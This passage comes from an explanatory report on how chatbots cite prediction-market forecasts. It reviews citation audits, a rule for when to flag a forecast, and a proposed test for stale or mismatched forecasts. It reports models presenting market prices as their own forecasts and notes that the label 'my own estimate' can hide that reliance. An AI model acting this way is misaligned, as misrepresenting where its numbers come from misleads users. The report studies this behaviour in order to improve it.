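This check goes beyond citation faithfulness, the degree to which a source supports the sentence attached to it. If the chatbot had written "There is a 12% chance of a departure in the next twelve months", anyone comparing that sentence with the article would see that the article doesn't support it. With "The chance is about 12%", the problem is visible only to someone who also reads the question. "On 20 October, a market gave a 12% chance of a departure by 31 December" is faithful to the article but doesn't answer the question. An attentive user might notice the dates, but the chatbot hasn't pointed out the mismatch.

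### What audits of citations have found

Several research groups have done large audits of the citations that search-augmented models give. They looked at general questions rather than questions about forecasts, and they checked each sentence against its source, not against what the user needed to know.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) came closest to the first three checks. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software then paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows the share of citations that passed each test for five of the models.

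| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% on links and above 80% on topic, but only 39–77% on facts. The fact scores may be somewhat too low because the software applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the link may have been there to support only the last one.

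Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the stated facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives the average drop as "42%", meaning percentage points. The shares with working links and relevant topics both stayed above 92%.

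The largest audit is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 questions posted in 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. Ten models from five companies answered all of the questions within the same 15 days. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations, and Seo and colleagues could fetch and evaluate the source for 761,495 of these.

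Researchers scored how faithfully each sentence reflected its source on a five-point scale and counted the bottom two levels as failures. By this standard, 30.6% of the citations distorted their source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of the failures, the cited page didn't contain the claim at all.

The results of CiteTrace and the experiment with tool calls conflict on whether more citations make matters worse. In CiteTrace, 33.7% of citations were distorted in answers with up to five citations, and 28.2% in answers with more than twenty. But that comparison mixes answers from different models. Onweller and colleagues varied how much the same model searched, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

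Seo and colleagues also scored 27.1% of citations as using a type of source that didn't suit the subject, and 5.1% as linking to a page whose purpose didn't suit the user's intent. The purpose score compares broad categories, such as a request for a fact and a page that promotes a product, so it doesn't show whether the source fits the specific question. An informative news article about the prime minister would pass whatever deadline it mentioned.

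According to the paper's abstract, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the introduction puts it at up to 90%. In the results, the 96% is a share of responses, not users, and applies only to the worst model. The share of responses with at least one flawed citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for a reasoning version of Grok. Nothing in the results matches the 90%. A response counted as flawed if any of its citations failed on any of the three scores, so one blog post cited on a medical question could be enough, even if it was cited accurately.

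In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so a user reading only the answers couldn't have told them apart. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations distorted the source. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations distorted the source.

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested nine public search and research products on 303 questions. It measured citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supported the statement. The abstract gives a range of 40–80%, but the full results run from 31.4% for GPT-5's ordinary web search to 79.1% for its deep research mode. The paper reports Gemini's research mode at 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

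Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that products often cited an irrelevant page when another page in their list of sources supported the statement. All these numbers are based on fairly rough judgments. A language model decided whether each page supported each statement, and its judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

The three audits used different questions, judges and definitions, and most of the models are now old, so averaging their results makes little sense. All three still show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

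An audit of forecasts would also need a copy of each cited page as the chatbot retrieved it. All three groups fetched the cited pages themselves after the models had answered. If auditors of forecasts did the same, a market's price could rise from 12 to 40 cents in the meantime, and they would mark an accurate citation as false.

### How a number loses its context

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking the source pages from the logs of the systems they studied. These were three open-source research systems, each made up of several language-model agents with separate jobs. Searchers extract or summarize text from web pages, researchers turn this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A number can therefore pass through several rewrites before a user sees it.

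To find where errors began, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received. They looked for four errors:

- The sentence goes beyond the material (a hallucination).
- It relies on material that had no citation.
- It has no citation of its own.
- Its citations cover only part of the material it relies on.

When a sentence in the final report lacked proper support, they checked the orchestrator first. If it had reproduced its material correctly, they checked the agent that had supplied the material, and so on until they found the error or reached the original page.

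In tests on 20 research tasks, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports from AI-Q, an Nvidia system, began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in the reports. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. An invented probability would look much the same to a user as a real one.

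AI-Q's researchers combine several pages into notes, and 70.8% of the sampled sentences from those notes contained mistakes. Its searchers copy extracts word for word from single pages, and only 3.8% of those were faulty. This suggests one way a forecast could lose its context. If a researcher shortens "12% by 31 December, as of 20 October" to "12% chance of leaving office", the orchestrator no longer has the dates and can't put them in the report. A word-for-word extract is safer, but only if it includes the deadline. The test for extracts was whether the full page supported them, so an extract that gave only the price from a market page would pass.

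Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be quite small. The ban on uncited information would also not help in the prime minister example, because the 12% has a citation.

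These results depend on an automated method that chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The method is accurate enough to show which agents cause most of the problems, but small differences are not very reliable.

### When the wording goes further than the source

An unsupported sentence is relatively easy to spot when the source doesn't mention the claim, but harder when the source makes nearly the same claim with an important limit, such as a date. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a benchmark that tests whether automated judges notice the difference.

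Each item contains a cited passage, a careful claim that the passage supports, and a stronger claim that goes beyond the passage in one respect. Both claims cite the same passage, so a good judge should score the careful claim higher. The table paraphrases one example of each type.

| What changes | Careful claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking a certain drug in pregnancy is associated with a risk to the child | Taking the drug causes the risk |
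| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a medieval plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | One drug was not superior to another in children with a type of prolonged seizure | The same, for patients of any age |
| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos | It currently has nine casinos |
| Number | One person with Ebola typically infects about 1.5 to 2.0 others | One person infects 2.0 others |

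Wang and colleagues drafted 433 items from existing collections of cited answers. Two research assistants independently reviewed every item, using only the passage and ignoring whether the claim was true. After resolving disagreements and removing unsuitable or surplus items, Wang and colleagues tested judges on 198 pairs, with 39 or 40 of each type.

The main measure is the violation rate, the share of pairs in which the stronger claim scores at least as high as the careful one. Ties count as violations because equal scores give no reason to prefer the careful wording. Unusable answers also count as violations.

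Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash, asking about each claim in a separate request. The ordinary prompt was "Does the cited passage support the claim?" A verdict of "fully supported" scored 1, "partially supported" scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. Together, the four models violated the expected order in 374 of 792 cases (47.2%).

The 47.2% violation rate includes ties in which a judge rejected both claims in a pair, so it isn't the share of exaggerated claims that the judges accepted. Counting ties as violations also explains why a simple count of shared words did better than the model judges, with a violation rate of 32.8%. Its scores are on a fine scale, so two claims rarely tie.

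The violation rate fell to 24.5% (194 of 792 cases) when the prompt asked whether the claim went further than the passage warranted. In this version, each claim scored 1 or 0. The careful claims scored 0.754 higher on average than the stronger ones, and the judges ordered 75.5% of the pairs correctly. Because these numbers are almost equal, the judges can have scored the stronger claim higher in only about one case. Nearly all the other violations were ties or unusable answers.

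A simpler prompt, which asked whether the passage supported the claim exactly as worded without listing the five types of exaggeration, also had a violation rate of 24.5%. When the prompt instead told judges to consider irrelevant qualities, such as fluency, the rate was 50.9%. Someone auditing forecasts should therefore probably ask whether the source supports the claim's exact wording, rather than just whether it supports the claim.

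With the ordinary prompt, the judges did best on changes of relation. Wang and colleagues report that changes of certainty, time and number were harder, and don't comment separately on scope. They also wrote a rule-based checker that looked for missing limits, such as a dated statement that had become a current one. Its violation rate was 23.2% overall but 43.6% for changes of time, even though they had designed its rules around the same five types of change. The figure for time is uncertain because it is based on only 39 pairs.

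Pairs of this kind could also help to test or train chatbots, but ForceBench covers only part of what can go wrong with a forecast. The error closest to what it covers is a chatbot turning "On 20 October, a market gave a 12% chance" into "Markets give a 12% chance". ForceBench tests whether a judge notices that a dated statement has become a current one, but not whether the source is too old to use. In the casino example, "As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos" is the right answer by ForceBench's standard, even if the user wants the number for 2026. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the age of sources because judging it requires more than one claim and one passage.

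ForceBench also leaves out most mismatched deadlines, because the annotators rejected pairs whose claims were about different events or times. Such pairs wouldn't suit the design anyway. "About 12% in the next twelve months" is a forecast of a different event, not a stronger version of the original forecast, and it may well be much too low.

### Would an exact quote help?

A chatbot could quote the source's exact words instead of just linking to a page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models relevant sections from four clinical guidelines and asked the models to answer 222 constructed questions and attach a short, exact quote to every claim. Software then checked whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quote supported the whole claim.

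Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5 mini, the best model, the figure was 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quote it attached recommended counselling the patient about aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks.

The missing support was usually elsewhere in the material. When the researchers had a language model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Part of the problem was that the original instructions asked for a short quote. When they asked instead for a quote that supported every point in the claim, Claude's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%.

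The same problem could easily arise with forecasts. "Traders put the chance at 12%" may be an exact quote, but readers can't use it to check the deadline. For that, the quote would have to include the event, the deadline and the date of the price, which often appear in different parts of a page. Even then, the price might be out of date. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a fully supported claim can rest on an outdated guideline.

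The clinical study's definition of widened scope is narrower than the one in ForceBench, where a claim about a particular group, place or version becomes general. It applies only when the quote itself states the narrower group and the claim repeats the quote's point but loosens or drops that limit. If the claim replaces the limit with a different one, the judge counts it as an unsupported addition.

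Suppose an auditor applied this definition to a quote that gives a 12% chance by 31 December. "The chance is 12%" would count as widened scope because it drops the deadline. "The chance is 12% in the next twelve months" would count as an unsupported addition because it substitutes another deadline. Both would mislead the user in the same way, so an audit that counted only widened scope would miss many mismatched forecasts.

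In the clinical study, 2,725 of the 3,145 claims that fell short were unsupported additions, and only 115 had widened scope. The second count may be low partly because the definition of widened scope was strict, so it isn't good evidence that models rarely widen a claim.

The judge in that study also saw the user's question and was told not to fault a claim for omitting a condition that the question already supplied. That is sensible in medicine, because if a nurse asks about a pregnant patient, the answer needn't repeat that she is pregnant. With a forecast, the same instruction could lead a judge to excuse "The chance is 12%" because the question specified twelve months, even if the source gave that figure for a different period. The instruction would need to add that the source's deadline must match the one in the question.

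A system that flags forecasts must also identify what is wrong with them, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had eight models sort 1,453 scientific citations into correct citations and nine types of error. Most of the incorrect citations contained errors that researchers had introduced on purpose. The models separated correct from incorrect citations well, with average F1 scores above 89%. F1 combines the share of incorrect citations a model finds with the share of its flagged citations that are in fact incorrect. This task was easier than it sounds, because in 431 of the 949 incorrect citations the source contained nothing that supported the claim.

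The models were much worse at recognizing an over-generalized claim, with F1 scores of 28–53% even when they reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 30%. A chatbot with this weakness might detect that a citation is faulty but be unable to explain that the market closes eleven months too early. The nine types of error don't include an outdated source, so a sentence that accurately reported October's odds would count as correct.

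## What should a chatbot say when no forecast fits exactly?

When a forecast doesn't exactly fit the user's question, a chatbot can quote it with the question it answers and its as-of date, look for a newer one, adjust it and show how, give its own forecast and label it as such, or say that it found no suitable forecast. A good answer often combines two or three of these. If the search shows that the event has already happened, the chatbot should say so.

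### Five possible responses

The best default is to quote the number with its question and date. "A market gives a 4% chance of a departure by 31 December, as of this morning" is accurate whatever the user asked, and it is only a few words longer than "about 4%". This works best when the forecast's question is close to the user's, or when the number sets a useful bound, as the 4% sets a minimum for the chance over the next twelve months. If the two questions differ a lot, the user may still overlook the difference, so the chatbot should point it out.

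Looking for a newer number makes sense when the old forecast answers the right question and someone is still updating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared market prices about ten days apart on 3,175 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts by AI systems and people. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the newer ones had a better score of 0.0767. If the newer prices were well calibrated, the difference implies a typical revision of about nine percentage points. The gain is probably larger for questions that are still uncertain, because half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Even a small gain usually justifies one more search, since searching takes little effort.

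Adjusting the number works best when both questions are about the same event and differ only in their deadlines. Even then, stretching a short forecast over a longer period can magnify small errors. If the risk of a departure is constant, a market price of 4 cents, or 4%, over 26 days implies 1 − 0.96^(365/26), or about 44%, over a year. A price of 3 cents would imply 35%, and 5 cents would imply 51%. Going from a long period to a short one is much safer, since 30% over a year implies 2.5% over 26 days and 31% implies 2.6%. Either way, the chatbot should show the original number and the assumption of constant risk, so that a user who knows about an upcoming confidence vote can reject the result.

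The model's own forecast is most useful when no existing forecast comes close and the model can research the question. The model should label the forecast as its own, because a user who reads "the chance is 30%" after a web search may assume that the number came from a market or a panel of forecasters. A sentence explaining the estimate also helps, since the user can't look it up anywhere.

When a question is too vague to have a probability, or the chatbot couldn't do the research, the best response is to say that it found no suitable forecast. It should also say where it looked, because one failed search is weak evidence that no forecast exists. On its own, this response gives the user no idea how likely the event is, so it's usually better to follow it with a related forecast or the chatbot's own estimate.

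### Is an imperfect number better than none?

One reason to quote an imperfect number is that the alternative is often vague prose, which can mislead too. People assign very different probabilities to words such as "unlikely" and "possible", according to research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The paper also tested language models and found that they rate such words as more probable than people typically do. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance, a typical reader may infer a lower number. Earlier studies cited in *U-Lens* (2026) found that expressions of uncertainty can change how far users trust an answer and what they decide.

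The argument against giving a bare percentage is that it looks precise and relevant even when it is neither, and a citation can make this worse. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, which answered with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random ones helped less than relevant ones. They used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, so most users would miss a forecast's deadline if it appeared only on the linked page.

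Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect among 4,927 US adults who read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews. Links raised trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or not. Neither experiment was about forecasts, and there seems to be no published study of how people read market odds in a chatbot's answer.

Whether a bare number helps depends on what the user would otherwise believe. Suppose the right answer is 30% and the user would have guessed 50%, which has a squared error of 0.04. A mismatched forecast of 20% would reduce the error to 0.01, but the 4% forecast would raise it to about 0.07. The user can't tell from the number alone whether it helps. If the answer includes the forecast's deadline, the user can at least see that 4% is a minimum.

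Stating the forecast's question and date answers much of the objection to quoting its number. This is harder when the question takes a paragraph to explain. A median date for "general AI" from Metaculus means little without its list of tests, and few users want to read the whole list. The chatbot could mention one surprising requirement, such as assembling a model car, to show that the question differs from what most people mean by AGI.

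### When is a flag worth it?

Let m be the chance that a quoted forecast has a problem serious enough to matter to the user. Suppose that missing a problem costs c and a needless warning costs d. Staying silent then costs mc on average, and flagging costs (1 − m)d. Flagging is better when mc > (1 − m)d, which rearranges to

m > d/(c + d).

If a missed problem is four times as bad as a needless warning, then c = 4 and d = 1, and the chatbot should warn the user when the chance of a problem exceeds 20%. At 30%, the expected harm is 1.2 from staying silent and 0.7 from warning. At 10%, it is 0.4 from staying silent and 0.9 from warning.

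The threshold for warning the user depends on the stakes. If the user is just curious, a missed problem may be no worse than a needless warning, which puts the threshold at a 50% chance of a problem. The threshold drops to 5% for someone about to bet their savings, if missing a problem might be nineteen times as bad as a needless warning.

By comparing the two dates, the chatbot can usually be almost certain that a deadline is mismatched. The threshold matters more when the chatbot has to guess, for example, whether last week's news has moved a price or whether a difference in definitions will affect the result.

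This rule assumes that a flag always works. If users notice and understand only a fraction a of flags, each flag on a real problem saves ac on average instead of c, and the threshold rises to d/(ac + d). If a is one half, a threshold of 20% rises to 33%. Flagging too often may also lower a. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) cites research showing that people start to treat repeated warnings as background text. It adds that users may read a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, which could raise their trust.

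A warning that appears on every answer can't help users tell which forecasts have problems, even if they read it every time. Suppose 20 out of 100 quoted forecasts have a problem. If all 100 answers carry the same warning, each still has a 20% chance of a problem. If the chatbot instead warns about 16 of the 20 bad forecasts and 8 of the 80 good ones, an answer with a warning has a 67% chance of a problem (16 out of 24), and an answer without one has a 5% chance (4 out of 76).

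Some models add a disclaimer to almost all of their medical advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models' advice on mental health, found that Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer, such as that it was not a doctor, in 91% of its responses. Twenty-one other models did so in fewer than 2%. Because Qwen's disclaimer appears so often, a user can't rely on it to tell risky advice from safe advice.

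The threshold doesn't prevent constant warnings by itself. If 30% of a chatbot's quoted forecasts had problems and it couldn't tell which ones, it would have to warn about all of them to follow the rule. The remedy is to get better at identifying the problem forecasts and to make each flag specific. A deadline and an as-of date stay useful even when they appear in every answer, because they differ from one forecast to the next. They also add only a few words, so d is close to zero and the chatbot should nearly always include them.

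A general signal of uncertainty may also discourage people from checking. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with colored highlighting that marked where the AI was more or less confident. The highlighting lowered trust, and these participants clicked on fewer results and spent less time evaluating them. No group saw only high-confidence highlighting, so the experiment can't separate the effects of high- and low-confidence highlighting, although Li and Aral conclude that both lower trust. A specific flag might work better because users would know what to check, but this needs testing.

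### What models do with a crowd forecast

Researchers have given models a crowd's forecast mainly to see whether it makes them more accurate. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then showed each model the human forecasters' median and let it revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made larger revisions when their first forecast was further from the crowd's. But averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's did slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

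*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without the crowd's forecast from about ten days earlier. With the crowd's forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107. Its score on questions generated from datasets, which have no crowd forecast, stayed at 0.138. Part of the improvement may be an artifact of the scoring, because ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's later forecast, which favors models that stay close to the crowd.

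By 2025, some models did little more than copy the forecasts they were given. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. In effect, it was relaying prices that were usually ten days old. The researchers point out that looking up the current prices would have been better.

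Copying was still a sensible strategy for many models. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs with and without the price, using a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average their changes made the forecast worse. These models had no access to news, so the result doesn't show that a model with search should repeat a price unchanged, but it is a reason to give users the original number next to any adjusted one.

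In Dominus, 442 of 527 forecasters also did worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price they saw, but the one in the prompt was about ten days older, so the result exaggerates how many would have done better by copying the price they were given. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying that older price would have.

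In all these experiments, the crowd had answered exactly the question the model was asked, so the results don't show whether a model would also copy a price with the wrong deadline.

### How good are a model's own forecasts?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on typical tournament questions. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far from statistically significant, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the separate Summer Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such agents.

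ForecastBench shows similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that nobody has checked whether the top systems mostly aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Metaculus's comparison uses more recent human forecasts.

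Most of these are specialized systems that run many searches and combine several forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered simple bots that gave a model a news summary and a standard prompt, which is closer to what an ordinary chatbot does. None reached the top ten of 173 bots, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top twenty. Newer models have since come out, but chatbot users rarely supply the written resolution criteria that these bots received.

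A chatbot's "own" forecast may also be based mostly on a market price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before one meeting, the system explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If a chatbot's estimate comes mostly from a market, the chatbot should say so and give the market's deadline. Otherwise, the label "my own estimate" will hide any mismatch between the market's question and the user's.

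Using a market price openly can be a good idea. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. Models with neither news nor prices scored 51.5, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. A chatbot that can't search should therefore be very reluctant to give numerical forecasts about current events.

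### A poor answer and a better one

In the prime minister example, the user asks on 5 December about the next twelve months. A poor answer is "Prediction markets put the chance at about 4%", with a link to the market.

A better answer is "I didn't find a forecast for the next twelve months. The closest is a market that gives a 4% chance of a departure by 31 December, as of 9 a.m. today. That covers only 26 days, so the chance over twelve months is probably much higher. My rough estimate is 30%, since prime ministers there have lasted about three years on average and I found no news of a resignation or a planned confidence vote."

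| Added phrase | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| "I didn't find a forecast for the next twelve months" | None of the published numbers answers the question directly |
| "by 31 December" | Which period the 4% covers |
| "as of 9 a.m. today" | Whether later news could have changed the price |
| "That covers only 26 days" | Why the 4% doesn't answer the question |
| "probably much higher" | In which direction the 4% is misleading |
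| "My own rough estimate" | No market or group of forecasters produced the 30% |
| "about three years on average" | Where the 30% mostly comes from |
| "no news of a resignation or a planned confidence vote" | The chatbot checked whether the event had happened and whether the risk was concentrated on one date |

An average of three years in office implies about a 28% chance of leaving in any one year if the risk is constant, so the user can check that 30% is reasonable. The chatbot didn't use the 44% implied by the market price, because a one-cent change in that price would move the result by about eight percentage points.

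The better answer doesn't mention whether the market counts a resignation on the day of the announcement or only when the prime minister leaves office. The distinction matters only if the prime minister announces a resignation before 31 December but stays on into January, and the chance of that is probably well below 20%. If the user wanted to buy the contract, the stakes would be higher, so the chatbot should explain the rule.

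## How could a chatbot be tested for this failure?

A tester could show a chatbot the same forecast several times, changing only the user's question or the date it is asked, and check whether the chatbot flags the forecast when it is outdated or doesn't match the question, and not otherwise. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### One forecast in four versions

Each test item would pair a dated user question with a source that gives a forecast's question, rules, as-of date and probability. For example, the source could be an article from 5 January 2026 reporting that Polymarket gave a 28% chance of a US strike on Iran by 31 March, followed by the contract's rules. The user asks on either 5 January or 21 February about a strike by either 31 March or 30 June. The table shows the four combinations, with Polymarket's actual prices for the user's question.

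| User asks on | User's deadline | Condition | Price that day | What the chatbot should flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 31 March | Fresh, matched | 28% | Nothing |
| 21 February | 31 March | Stale, matched | 63% | The 28% is almost seven weeks old |
| 5 January | 30 June | Fresh, mismatched | 35% | The 28% covers only the time to 31 March |
| 21 February | 30 June | Stale, mismatched | 63–75% | Both problems |

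The last price is a range because the chance of a strike by June must be between the 63% for March and the 75% for the end of the year.

The source is identical in all four versions, so a chatbot can't infer the right response from its wording. Ahmed and colleagues tested facts in the same way, showing models one piece of evidence at two dates. The paired claims in ForceBench also differ in only one respect.

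A forecast is sound for a question if it is neither stale nor mismatched. The tester needs a threshold for staleness, such as a move of at least five points in the market's price for the same question. A smaller move means little because prices for the same event typically differ by two to four cents between exchanges.

Three of the four versions are unsound, so the test needs additional sound items, including some that look suspicious. One could be an old forecast whose market has barely moved, and another could be a source that describes the user's event in different words. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for chatbots' memory, includes similar decoys in which one fact seems to replace another but both are true.

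A chatbot can't tell whether an old price still holds unless it can look for news. If it sees only the source, its best answer is that the price is almost seven weeks old and may have changed, whether or not the market has moved. Old but still accurate forecasts are therefore a fair test only if the chatbot can search pages published before the user's date.

### What to measure

The unflagged relay rate is the share of unsound items on which the chatbot quotes the forecast without flagging the problem. The detection rate is the share of unsound items on which it flags the problem. These two rates can add up to less than 100%, because the chatbot may leave out the forecast, perhaps after finding a better one. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags.

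An answer such as "28% as of 5 January" gives the date but doesn't flag it as a problem, so it counts as neither a detection nor a false alarm. The tester should still record whether each answer gives the as-of date and the deadline.

A flag should also name the right problem. If a user asks on 5 January about a strike by 30 June, and the chatbot warns that the 28% is old when the actual problem is that it answers a different question, the chatbot has noticed a problem but misinformed the user about it. When a forecast is both stale and mismatched, the tester can score the two flags separately.

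A test could separate outdated answers from mismatched ones, as *AusClinBench* (2026) does when testing models on Australian clinical rules. Among 153 wrong answers that the researchers could classify, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% another country's rule, and 12% a value that appears in no rule. The models gave 571 wrong answers in total, so these shares may not hold for the rest.

Where the outcome is known, the tester can also calculate a Brier score for the probability the chatbot gives as its answer. The US struck Iran a week after 21 February, so an answer of 28% that day would have scored 0.72², or about 0.52, and an answer of 63% would have scored about 0.14. A single outcome depends heavily on luck, so if a market covers the user's exact question, the squared difference between the chatbot's number and the market's price is a steadier measure. For an answer of 28% and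 a market price of 63%, it is 0.35², or about 0.12, and the tester can calculate it on the day of the answer.

Answers without a probability have no Brier score, so the tester should report how many there are. Otherwise, a chatbot could improve its average score by declining the hard questions.

### An example with 200 items

Suppose the test has 100 unsound and 100 sound items, each based on a different question, and the chatbot quotes the forecast every time. It flags 60 of the unsound items and 20 of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 60%, its unflagged relay rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is 20%.

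The gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The gap is zero for a chatbot that always warns, because both rates are 100%, and for one that never warns, because both are 0%. It is close to zero for a chatbot that warns at random. The gap therefore measures whether the chatbot can tell sound forecasts from unsound ones, which the detection rate alone does not.

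The share of flags that are correct is less useful, because it depends on what share of the forecasts are unsound. In this test, 60 of the 80 flags are correct, or 75%. If only 20% of the forecasts the chatbot quotes in real use were unsound, it would produce 120 correct flags and 160 false alarms per 1,000 forecasts, so only 43% of its flags would be correct.

With 100 items of each kind, the standard error of the gap is

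√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 28 to 52 points. A second chatbot with a gap of 50 points might be no better than the first, because the difference between them would have a standard error of about nine points. To reduce the standard error of one chatbot's gap to two points, the tester would need about 1,000 items of each kind.

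These simple intervals are slightly too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that 95% intervals for a proportion based on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here gives 50–69% for the detection rate and 13–29% for the false alarm rate.

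The standard error of the gap changes if items share a question. Suppose the 100 sound items are versions of the same questions as the 100 unsound ones, and all 20 false alarms occur on questions where the chatbot also flags the unsound version. The standard error then falls to 4.9 points, because some questions prompt a warning in either version and subtracting one rate from the other removes that effect.

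Using many unsound versions of the same question has the opposite effect, because the chatbot will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The same applies to repeated answers to one question. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for such repetition can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A thousand answers to twenty questions are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

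### When the future leaks into the test

A recent model's training data may include the US strike, which weakens the Iran item as a test. If the prompt gives the date as 5 January, the model might flag a sound 28% as far too low. If the date is 21 February, it might flag the 28% because of the strike, without taking the date into account. This leakage could raise both the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

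*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to forget doesn't work because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much a model's scores benefit from recall on questions resolved before its training data ended, and then adjusting the scores. Testing only on events from after the model's training is simpler.

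Tests that rely on a model's training cutoff require care, because the cutoffs that companies publish are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year. It did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly described a meeting on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds news to its instructions.

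Search is another source of leakage. Researchers who test forecasters on past events often set a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each, and set the filter to exclude pages from after the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question, and a language model graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

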